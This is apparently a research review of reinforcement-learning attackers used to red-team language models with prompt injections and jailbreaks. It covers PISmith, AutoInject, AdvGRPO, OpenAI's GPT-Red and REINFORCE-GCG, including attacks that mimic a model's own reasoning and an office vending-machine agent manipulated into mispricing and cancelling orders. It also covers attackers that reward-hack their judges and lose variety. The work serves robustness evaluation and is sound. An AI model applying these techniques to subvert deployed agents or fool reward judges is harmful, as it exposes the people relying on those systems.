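PISmith does not use a second target. Yin and colleagues argue that plain GRPO fails against strong defences in two ways. First, the attacker overfits to the few attempts that happened to work, and its outputs become nearly identical before it has found a good attack. Second, if it keeps exploring, its rare successes carry too little weight among all the failures.

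For the first problem they use an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the attacker's choices are, and the bonus rewards it for keeping its options open. The KL penalty already contains something similar, because it splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Minimising the first part is useful because it keeps the entropy $H(\pi)$ high. Minimising the second pulls the attacker back towards the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which was not trained to attack this defence. PISmith keeps only the first part, as an entropy bonus. The bonus is strongest when rewards are low and fades as they rise. It also switches off whenever entropy is above a cap, because an attacker rewarded for randomness without limit ends up writing gibberish.

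To address the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of successful attempts by a factor that can approach 5 when successes are rare. In a group of 15 attempts with one success, plain GRPO gives the success an advantage of +3.74 and each of the fourteen failures −0.27, so the advantages sum to zero. PISmith multiplies the success's advantage by 4.47, to about +16.7, and leaves the failures unchanged, so the update mostly reinforces the successful attempt.

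Yin and colleagues tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign-70B, across 13 benchmarks. All the trained attackers used the same base model and training data.

| Attacker | Success within ten tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 13% | 5% |
| RL-Hammer | 70% | 48% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | – | 9% |
| PISmith without the extra weight on successes | – | 57% |
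| PISmith | 100% | 87% |

Most of the improvement comes from the entropy bonus. The extra weight on successes helps little without it, probably because an attacker that has stopped exploring finds few successes to weight.

PISmith's lead over RL-Hammer depends heavily on the benchmark. On InjecAgent, where Wen and colleagues developed RL-Hammer, the two attackers perform almost equally against the same target, at 99% and 98% per try. On a set of long documents where the user demands only the answer, PISmith scored 61% and RL-Hammer 1%. Both had trained on 100 short question-answering examples, so this comparison tests how well the attacks carry over to unfamiliar tasks as much as how well each method copes with sparse rewards. Broader training data raised PISmith's average success per try from 87% to 99% when Yin and colleagues used 300 examples from three datasets.

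Some of the strategy also came from people, because the attacker's prompt on these 13 benchmarks included a suggested way to disguise the injection. The plain GRPO attacker made no progress with the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference in the methods' results. But an attacker without the hint might have taken longer to get its first success.

PISmith still needs a first success to learn from. When every attempt in a group fails, there is no success signal to multiply, so only the entropy bonus can change the attacker's weights. The bonus makes the attacker vary its attempts but gives no information about which came closer to succeeding. That could well be enough if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, but probably not if only one in a million does.

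### Scoring the failures

Another solution is to give failed attempts different scores, so that the attacker can learn from the better failures. GRPO's normalisation makes this very powerful but a little dangerous, because small differences in score can count as much as large ones. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but two earn a bonus of 0.05 for correct formatting. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so those two attempts get advantages of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, exactly as if the two had succeeded.

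Wen and colleagues tried a separate reward for correct formatting, and the attacker perfected the format at the expense of the attack, "even with a small weight on this reward". Padmakumar and colleagues gave well-formatted failures a slightly higher reward than badly formatted ones, and their training worked. The difficulty of the targets probably explains the difference. Padmakumar and colleagues attacked ordinary open models, where real successes may have been frequent enough to dominate the groups. With a harder target, any partial score will control the training until attacks start to succeed, so it needs to reward progress toward a successful attack.

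AutoInject (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, *Learning to Inject*, 2026) gets its partial score by comparing attacks. It keeps the best attack found so far and, for each new attempt, asks a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, which of the two is more likely to succeed. The probability that GPT-4o-mini assigns to the new attempt becomes part of the reward, so two failed attempts can get different scores. The comparison counts for less as training progresses so that it doesn't outweigh real successes.

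AutoInject trains a small attacker, with 1.5 billion parameters, separately on each test case with a budget of 260 queries. This makes the method closer to a search than to a reusable attacker, and its success rates are for cases it trained on. On AgentDojo, it succeeded on 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of the benchmark's fixed templates, and on 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 1.6% for the best template. It also reached 21.9% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, but the percentages in that test fit a set of about 32 cases, so this result is probably seven successes and is weak evidence.

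Chen and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time, using AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

On the easy target, an untrained attacker given enough tries already reached 90.5% success, and the comparison made little difference. On the hard target, the comparison added 11.6 points when the attacker was learning from it, but only 2 points when the attacker's weights were frozen. We would expect this pattern if the comparison helps by giving the attacker something to learn from between successes.

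The weakness is that GPT-4o-mini receives the goal, the context and the two attacks, but not the target's responses, so it can only predict how well the attacks work. If the injections it rates as persuasive differ from the ones that work on the target, early training will push the attacker toward the wrong kind of attack.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which applies partial scores to jailbreaks. GPT-4.1 grades each attempt on separate scales from 0 to 1. The first grade is for how far the target's reply achieves the goal. The second is for the attacker's prompt, based on its coherence, faithfulness to the goal and use of the assigned strategy. Attackers that reason before writing get a third grade for their reasoning, because safety-trained models often decide against the task while reasoning.

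Adding such scores together before normalising would let the most variable score dominate. AdvGRPO normalises each score within the group, then combines them and normalises again across the batch. It also uses a curriculum in which the attacker learns to write a single message, then to carry on a conversation of up to five turns, seeing each reply. The attacker faces a defender that is also training only after it has learned single-message attacks.

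The best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 90.0% and 91.0% on two jailbreak benchmarks against GPT-4.1. It already scored about 60% before training, so sparse rewards were hardly an obstacle. Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, is a better test of learning from sparse rewards. With a single message, its scores rose from 0.0% and 0.5% before training to 79.1% and 71.0% after. Its reasoning score started near zero and rose after about ten training steps.

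It is less clear which component is responsible for the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the separate normalisation and the curriculum one at a time, but they measured the effect on the defender that trained alongside the attacker. Removing either one made the defender somewhat less safe. Measuring the effect on the attacker, as was done for AutoInject, would give better evidence of whether the extra scores solve the sparse-reward problem.

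The four methods rely on different things going right before the hard target gives way:

| Method | What the attacker learns from while every attempt on the hard target fails | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Successes on an easier target | The two targets share some weaknesses |
| PISmith | Nothing specific, but it keeps varying its attempts | The target yields now and then |
| AutoInject | Another model's comparison of two attacks | That model can tell which failure was closer |
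| AdvGRPO | Grades for the reply, the prompt and the reasoning | Higher grades lead towards real success |

An evaluator can use several of these methods at once. AdvGRPO's curriculum and RL-Hammer's second target both make the task easier at first, and either could be combined with PISmith's entropy bonus.

### GPT-Red

The attackers in these four methods are small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI trained at a much larger scale. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

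GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that the attacker and the models defending against it trained at the same time. One round works like this:

1. The system picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender as often as its budget allows, then submits one.
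4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, and the attacker gets a reward of 0.
5. The defender resumes its task with the valid attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
7. Both models update their weights.

The third step lets the attacker learn within a single attempt. Each trial returns the defender's full behaviour, comments from judge models and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens, so GPT-Red frequently has more than text-only access. In a test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack over several queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

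Letting the attacker run several trials before submitting also reduces the sparse-reward problem. If each trial succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker that gets 20 independent trials will find a working attack 18% of the time. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains no success then falls from 92% to about 20%. This requires 160 trials per group instead of eight, but an attacker that learns from its failures should do better than independent trials would.

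The checks in the fourth step matter because an attacker with this much freedom can easily cheat, for example by editing something that no real outsider could reach. For jailbreaks, the system also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation.

Early runs used only one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders, including models robust to different kinds of attack. When they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, many of the attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. The weaker defenders probably also serve the same purpose as the easy target in RL-Hammer, supplying successes while the attacker is still learning to beat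 the stronger ones. As the defenders improve, the task gets harder at about the pace the attacker can manage.

#### Results against people and GPT-5.5

The main comparison uses scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human competitors' attacks with new ones written by GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, and measured their success against GPT-5.1. Without access to the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans, and it did better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans or GPT-5.5.

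GPT-Red had some advantages here. It trained against OpenAI's past models, and GPT-5.1 may well have been one of them. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people might find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better controlled, because both models could query the defender and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights. In another test, both tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red continued to make progress after GPT-5.5 stalled.

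GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The result covers only one machine, but it shows that the attacks can work outside the training environment.

#### Training GPT-5.6

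OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training data. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time in an internal copy of the competition. One kind of attack that GPT-Red discovered plants text that looks like the target's own reasoning. On a test set of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

A model trained on one attacker's output can be expected to resist that attacker. OpenAI held out some whole datasets and all of agentic coding, and robustness there was lower, though still above 50% and as high as 89%. The outside attacker in *Climbing the Hill* beat GPT-5.6-Terra on nearly half of its test cases within ten tries. The tests differ, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red clearly doesn't extend to every trained attacker.

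#### Where token search fits in

In their review of earlier work, Wallace and colleagues describe discrete optimisation, the family of methods that includes GCG, as "distinct and complementary" to their own approach. They set it aside because of the access and queries it needs and because it transfers poorly to new models. Their view that the methods are complementary is an opinion, not an experimental result.

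The distinction between a trained attacker and a search algorithm is also not sharp, because the attacker can run a search itself. GPT-Red can write and run code in a terminal, which it uses to fill in templates, repeat strings and combine strategies. In one example, it found a secret PIN with a search algorithm it chose itself, repeatedly dividing up the possibilities and querying the defender to see which part contained the PIN.

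The attacker could in principle also write a token search. It has no gradients, but it can score candidate swaps if it has access to the defender's token probabilities, and in the experiment by Hofer and colleagues, random swaps scored by the target did as well as swaps chosen by gradient. The trials would take a lot of compute, since each one runs the defender through part of a task, while GCG needs only a forward pass. It might be more practical to give the attacker an efficient token search as a tool and let training determine when to call it.

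## Reward hacking and loss of variety in trained attackers

An attacker's reward can rise without the attacker getting better at finding weaknesses. Sometimes the attacker exploits a flaw in the scoring, which is called reward hacking and makes the target look weaker than it is. The attacker can also lose variety, so that its successes are real but nearly identical and the evaluation keeps finding the same weakness. If a developer patches only that weakness, the success rate falls but the other weaknesses remain, and the target can look stronger than it is.

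### High scores without real success

StruQ is a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. Nasr and colleagues tested it with an attacker that had to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task. The reward depended only on the probability that the model assigned to that phrase. The attacker could include the phrase in its own text, and it quickly learned that repeating a string many times made the model more likely to echo it. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns whether or not they have been trained to resist injections, so the high reward was not evidence of how well StruQ works.

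The defence did turn out to be weak. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand, and their reported RL attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating system instructions. But the score alone was not enough to distinguish those attacks from the repetition trick.

An attacker can also exploit a reward with several parts by pursuing the easiest part and neglecting the rest. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained jailbreak attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. Half of the success reward came from a moderation classifier that flags unsafe text, and half from a yes-or-no question about the particular goal, such as whether the reply explained how to embezzle money. The attackers mostly optimized for the classifier. The three versions of the method succeeded 79%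 to 89% of the time as measured by the classifier, but 3% to 15% of the time as measured by the question about the goal.

Averaging the two halves allowed this, since an attacker that ignores the goal can still collect half the reward. Multiplying is safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each reply as

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},$$

where $a$ is how well the reply matches the goal, $c$ is how harmful it is and $d$ is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A reply that has nothing to do with the goal gets 0, however harmful it is. The formula still has a gap, though. A detailed, on-topic and completely harmless reply has $a = 10$, $c = 0$ and $d = 10$, which earns 0.5. If every other attempt in the group scored near zero, GRPO would treat that reply as a big win.

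The judge can also be wrong. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one example, the model politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave that reply a 94% chance of being toxic. It gave 51% to another reply, which makes the silly but harmless claim that college football is not a real activity. If these examples are representative, many of the 196 are false alarms that the attacker had learned to trigger.

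### Catching reward hacking

Reward hacking looks exactly like progress in the reward log, so the evaluator also has to log some other measure of success and check for a gap between the two. A sudden jump in reward isn't a reliable sign of hacking, because a real breakthrough can look the same. Against Data Sentinel, a defence that uses a secret key to detect injections, the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained scored badly until it found a few partly successful attacks midway through training, and then it improved very quickly.

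The simplest second measure is a judge that is not used in training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses GPT-4o as this judge at test time, and human ratings largely agreed with the automated scores. If the reward keeps climbing while the attack success rate measured by the second judge stays flat, the attacker has probably found a flaw in the first judge. It helps if the two judges are different kinds of model, since similar classifiers may well make the same mistakes.

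An exact success test that is separate from the reward, like AgentDojo's programs, is better still. But even an exact test has to measure the right thing. A program that looked for the fixed phrase in a StruQ model's output might well have counted an echo as a success.

Reading samples catches problems that nobody thought to measure, and it doesn't take many. If a trick accounts for a tenth of the apparent successes, a random sample of 30 of them has a 96% chance of including it.

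### Why a success-only reward reduces variety

Suppose an attacker has two patterns, A, which works 60% of the time, and B, which works 50% of the time. Using them equally gives an average reward of 0.55, and using only A gives 0.60. Nothing in the reward offsets that difference, so training pushes the attacker towards A, even though the developer would want to know about B too. The attacker then tries B less often, so it has fewer chances to learn where B works better.

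A KL penalty limits the drift, but a small one limits it very little. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give a formula for the attacker that maximises the reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta},$$

where $s(x)$ is the average reward for attack $x$ and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. If the original model writes A and B equally often, the optimal attacker writes A $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 2.7 times as often. With $\beta = 0.005$, a weight that appears in the experiment below, it is nearly 500 million times as often. Real training runs stop long before they reach this optimum, but this is where they are heading.

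Loss of variety shows up in the logs as falling entropy and a growing share of attacks that start with the same words, but the success rate on a single model can stay high. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with and without two safeguards, a penalty for similar attacks and a defender that trains alongside the attacker. Without either safeguard, the attacker's entropy collapsed and it repeated fixed templates. Its diversity score was 0.004, compared with 0.588 for the attacker with both safeguards. Yet it succeeded more often on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, 98.2% of the time against 85.4%. Both attackers did poorly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the collapsed one did worse, succeeding 0.2% of the time against 6.6%.

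### Where the narrowing starts

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker lost variety while training against a learning defender. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the effect in three runs. In each run, the attacker lost more than a third of its variety while the success rate kept rising. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looks for the cause.

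The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In each iteration, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a HarmBench classifier marks each attack as a success or a failure, and GRPO updates the attacker using only that mark as the reward. Tava ran three arms for 24 iterations. The defender trains on successful attacks after every second iteration in the co-trained arm and never changes in the frozen arm. The third arm matches the co-trained arm, except that the attacker's learning rate is half as high.

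To measure variety, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An encoder converts each whole attack into a single embedding that represents its meaning. For each request $b$, $d_b$ is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of its attacks, which is small when they are similar. Attack diversity retention, or ADR, compares this with the untrained attacker:

$$\mathrm{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

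An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and an ADR of 0.5 means the average distance has halved. The success rates below are for individual attacks on the same 26 requests, all against the untrained defender.

| Arm | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0% | 83.7% |
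| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3% | 53.4% |

Training the defender only delayed the loss of variety. It appeared to prevent most of the loss at iteration 12, but by iteration 24 the co-trained arm had lost almost as much variety as the frozen arm. The half-rate arm looks best throughout, but partly because it had learned less. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 for the co-trained arm, 0.75 for the half-rate arm and 0.68 for the frozen arm.

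Tava considered six possible causes:

| Possible cause | How it would reduce variety | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Defender adaptation | The defender blocks most attacks, leaving few that work | Not required, since the frozen arm narrowed first |
| Success edge | Some patterns work more often from the start | Present in every arm |
| Reward reinforcement | Training makes successful patterns more common | Fits the records, but not tested directly |
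| Row cap | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which might be a skewed sample | Ruled out, since the sample matched the rest |
| Update size | A few huge updates push the attacker into a corner | Not the main cause, since the half-rate arm narrowed with small updates |
| Measurement | ADR falls for some other reason, such as longer attacks | Explains part of the fall |

For each attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request in the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, which is consistent with the reward reinforcing successful attacks. The advantage was about the same whether the defender was frozen or had just been updated. From the first iteration, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general, so rewarding success favoured a narrower set.

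In the last four iterations of the co-trained arm, 83% to 88% of the 1,536 training attacks per iteration opened with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely stopped producing attacks that still worked about half the time. GRPO's advantages help explain this shift. While the common opening was spreading, attacks that used it had positive advantages on average. Once nearly every attack used it, their average advantage was close to zero, and that of the remaining attacks was negative.

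#### How far to trust these results

Each arm ran only once, and the results are noisy. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their ADRs differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. The gap at iteration 12 is much larger, and the frozen arm was also well below all three earlier co-training runs, so the delay is probably real. The results after iteration 12 are exploratory because Tava decided to continue after seeing the first half.

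ADR is only a rough measure of what an evaluator cares about. Attacks grew longer during training, and comparing only attacks of similar length raises the final figures to 0.68 for the co-trained arm, 0.57 for the frozen arm and 0.84 for the half-rate arm. These figures also come from a single encoder. A count of shared three-word sequences showed no comparable decline because the attacks shared so few to begin with, so an evaluator who logged only word overlap would have missed the problem.

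The bigger gap is that Tava never changed the reward, so the experiment can't prove that the reward caused the attacker to use fewer kinds of attack. The higher success rate might also come from the judge's errors, since nobody checked its decisions by hand. If the judge overscores one style of attack, then the attacker lost variety because it was hacking the reward, and the two problems are the same.

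### What the remedies cost

Hong and colleagues add a novelty bonus to the reward, which is larger for attacks that differ from everything the attacker has written so far, as measured by word overlap and embedding similarity. An entropy bonus doesn't take earlier attacks into account, so the attacker can keep choosing at random among the same few. In their tests, the entropy bonus alone added little variety. Raising the sampling temperature helped more, but far less than the novelty bonus, and a larger KL penalty increased variety but made the attacks less successful.

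They found that the novelty bonus cost nothing in success rate, and against models that follow instructions it even raised it. Those targets were small models from 2023 or earlier. Beutel and colleagues tried the same idea against GPT-4 Turbo, and it did much worse:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success-only reward | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
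| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several steps | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, several steps, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The 69% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 42 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means at least one run succeeded only about 20% of the time. Padmakumar and colleagues got similarly uneven results from a diversity reward, which improved some of their attackers but made other runs collapse.

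The last three rows use Beutel and colleagues' method. A language model first writes thousands of different goals, each with a grading question. The attacker receives one goal and an example attack, and gets a higher reward if its own attack is similar to the example. Because the examples are all different, this keeps the attacks varied. In the multi-step version, the attacker writes a series of attacks for the same goal, and gets a higher reward when each one differs from the earlier ones, which it can see. The style reward removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so the attacker gets no reward for changing the topic and has to change its tactics.

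These versions had success rates 7, 10 and 17 percentage points lower than the success-only reward. The figures are averages over ten attacks per goal, so they may overstate the loss. Counting only the best of the ten attacks, both the success-only attacker and the multi-step attackers reached 100%. On prompt injections, where the question about the goal was the only measure of success, adding steps did not visibly reduce success. The rate was 32% with one step and 42% or 35% with several, depending on the diversity reward.

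Adding a reward for variety gives the attacker another score to exploit. Wen and colleagues report that attackers tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives. Beutel and colleagues found that padding an attack with arbitrary text easily raised its diversity score, so they added a length penalty to prevent this. Attacks from their novelty-bonus runs also scored higher on diversity than those from the attacker rewarded only for success, but looked much the same to a human reader.

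Yun and colleagues change the target instead. They train their attacker for a while against a small open model, then fine-tune that model to refuse every attack that has succeeded so far. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and repeat the process, for about five rounds. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so each new attacker has to find different ones.

Yun and colleagues added this to GFlowNet, which trains an attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of maximising it. They then tested each method's attacks on a model trained on the other's. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, and plain GFlowNet's 0.07%. Yun and colleagues call this a more than 400-fold improvement, but the ratio is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The 31% is the meaningful number, since it shows that the new method found many attacks that training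 on GFlowNet's attacks did not cover.

The extra rounds of fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time. They also don't appear to have lowered the success rate, which in one comparison was 87.35% for the new method and 82% for plain GFlowNet. However, the same 87.35% also appears for a run with a different classifier, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

Their results show another weakness of embedding distance. Plain GFlowNet scored fairly well on it, but many of its prompts were variations on how to find out where somebody lives. Yun and colleagues therefore also measured how often two prompts fell into different categories of harm, and the older methods did much worse on that measure.

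Retraining the target worked for Tan and colleagues but only delayed the problem for Tava, probably because Tava's defender never learned enough to make the old attacks fail. Each of its updates was small, and 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded at the end of training. Tava also never reset the attacker. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, co-training did far more for variety than the similarity penalty. The diversity score fell from 0.588 to 0.514 without the penalty and to 0.156 without co-training. Both measures reduced attack success on the first model, which was 85.4% with both in place, 90.9% without the penalty and 95.1% without co-training.

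These success rates don't reflect two drawbacks of retraining the target for an evaluator. The evaluator needs permission to fine-tune the target, and after the first round the attacker is no longer attacking the model under test. Attacks from later rounds are evidence about the original model only if they also work on it, so the evaluator has to test them there too.

### The same problems in token search

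The reward that failed on StruQ was the probability of a fixed phrase, which GCG also normally optimises. The flaw was therefore in the reward, so a token search could exploit it too, although 20 or 30 editable tokens leave less room for repetition.

Using a learned judge as the search objective could be riskier. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes TOMPA, a method that uses reinforcement learning to find meaningless token strings that score highly on a reward model, a network trained to rate replies. It needs only the score. Token search would probably find such strings sooner than an attacker that starts with prose. The risk is greatest when the judge reads the attack along with the reply, because the optimised tokens can then influence the judge directly. Showing the judge only the original request and the reply prevents this.

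GCG loses variety in a different way. It has no weights that training could narrow, and each run starts afresh but keeps only one string. Beutel and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks also find a narrow set of suffixes. Strings that look unrelated may exploit the same weakness, since they all push the model towards the same affirmative phrase. An evaluator who wants variety should probably change that phrase and the position of the tokens as well as the random seed. Retraining the target model between runs should also work, because it depends only on the old attacks failing, however the attacker found them.

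## Putting a reinforcement-learning objective inside token search

GCG can make a model begin with the affirmative target phrase and still fail to elicit a harmful response. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a GCG suffix made Gemma 1.1 7B open with the target phrase more than 60% of the time, but the model then continued harmlessly. The paper's method keeps GCG's search but replaces its objective with one from REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. Mathematically, this is the closest published combination of token search and reinforcement learning, and it uses no attacker model.

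### The target model as the policy

Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the target model writes the reply $y$ when given the input $x$, and $r(y)$ for the judge's score of that reply, from 0 to 1. The attack looks for

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[r(y)],$$

which is the average score of the target's own replies. Ordinary GCG maximises $p(y_{\text{aff}} \mid x)$ instead, where $y_{\text{aff}}$ is the affirmative target.

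If $r(y)$ equals the true probability that $y$ is harmful, the average score is the probability that the input produces a harmful reply. Harmful replies then count regardless of their first words, and a reply that agrees and then refuses scores zero.

In the previous two sections, the policy was an attacker model and training changed its weights. Here the policy is the target model, whose weights stay fixed while the search changes only the input. Changing the input changes the distribution of replies, so the search can optimize the input in place of the weights.

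### Deriving the gradient

The expected reward is a sum over all possible replies, and only the probabilities in it depend on the input:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_x\, p(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can add up every possible reply, and in this form the sum is not an average that sampling could estimate. The log-derivative identity fixes that. The derivative of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and therefore

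$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The attacker can now estimate the gradient by sampling a few replies from the target, having the judge score them, and averaging $\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$ over the replies, weighted by score. The judge can be a black box, as with a trained attacker, but the attacker needs white-box access to the target to backpropagate through it to the input tokens, as in GCG.

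Geisler and colleagues also subtract a baseline. They use the leave-one-out version, in which the baseline for each reply is the average reward of the others. For $K$ replies, the weight on reply $i$ is

$$w_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

For independent samples, this baseline doesn't depend on the reply it applies to, so the average gradient stays the same. Suppose four replies score 0, 0, 0.2 and 1.0:

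| Reward | Average of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | +0.93 |

The loss is $-\sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid x)$. Lowering it makes the fully harmful reply more likely and the other three less likely. The reply that scored 0.2 is among those three because its score is below the average of the rest, but the search pushes it down less strongly than the two refusals. Plain GCG is the special case with one fixed reply and a weight of 1.

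GRPO would give the same pattern on a larger scale, which makes no difference here because GCG only ranks swaps and candidates.

As in GRPO, identical rewards make every weight zero. To avoid this, Geisler and colleagues add an imaginary extra reply with a reward of 0.1 to each baseline. If all four replies fail completely, each then gets a weight of −0.025, and the search moves away from all of them. If all four succeed completely, each gets +0.225, and the search reinforces all of them. In the mixed example above, the extra reply changes the weights only slightly, to −0.325, −0.325, −0.075 and +0.925.

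Making four particular refusals less likely is weak guidance, though, because the probability could easily move to other refusals.

### The modified GCG loop

One step of REINFORCE-GCG goes like this:

1. Generate replies to the current input and have the judge score them.
2. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss over those replies.
3. Use the gradient to shortlist swaps and make 512 candidates, exactly as in GCG.
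4. Compute the loss of each candidate and continue from the best one.

The last step keeps the replies and their rewards fixed and recalculates only how likely each candidate makes those replies, because drawing even two new replies per candidate would take over a thousand generations in every iteration.

The replies in the first step come from four sources:

| Reply | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
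| Seed | A phrase chosen in advance, normally the affirmative target, which the target model then continues |
| Random | One sample from the target at a temperature of 0.7 |
| Greedy | The reply the target gives when it always picks the most likely next token |
| Most likely harmful | A harmful reply from earlier in the run, once there is one |

The identity holds for replies sampled from $p(y \mid x)$. Only the random reply is sampled, and even that one comes from a slightly narrowed distribution. The other three are hand-picked, so the estimate is biased. Geisler and colleagues omit importance sampling, a standard correction that multiplies each term by the reply's probability under the target divided by its probability under the sampler. An exact correction would also undermine the reason for hand-picking replies, since an affirmative phrase with a one-in-a-million probability would get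 almost no weight.

Without the seed, the attack would face the same sparse rewards as a trained attacker, because a safety-trained model refuses nearly everything at the start. The seed always gets a reward of at least 0.5, whatever the judge's score. Before the first harmful reply appears, a typical group therefore contains a seed with a reward of 0.5 and two refusals with rewards of 0, and their weights are about +0.47, −0.20 and −0.20. The attack therefore starts close to ordinary GCG, with an extra push away from the current refusals.

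Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, later gave a tidy account of which replies the search ought to use. Dividing the gradient by the expected reward gives

$$\nabla_x \log \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi(y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

So maximising expected harm is the same, at each step, as raising the likelihood of target replies drawn from $\pi$. This distribution favours replies that are both harmful and already fairly likely, and the "most likely harmful" reply is a crude sample from it. But the equivalence doesn't make such replies easier to find. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from $\pi$ is hard exactly when harmful replies are rare.

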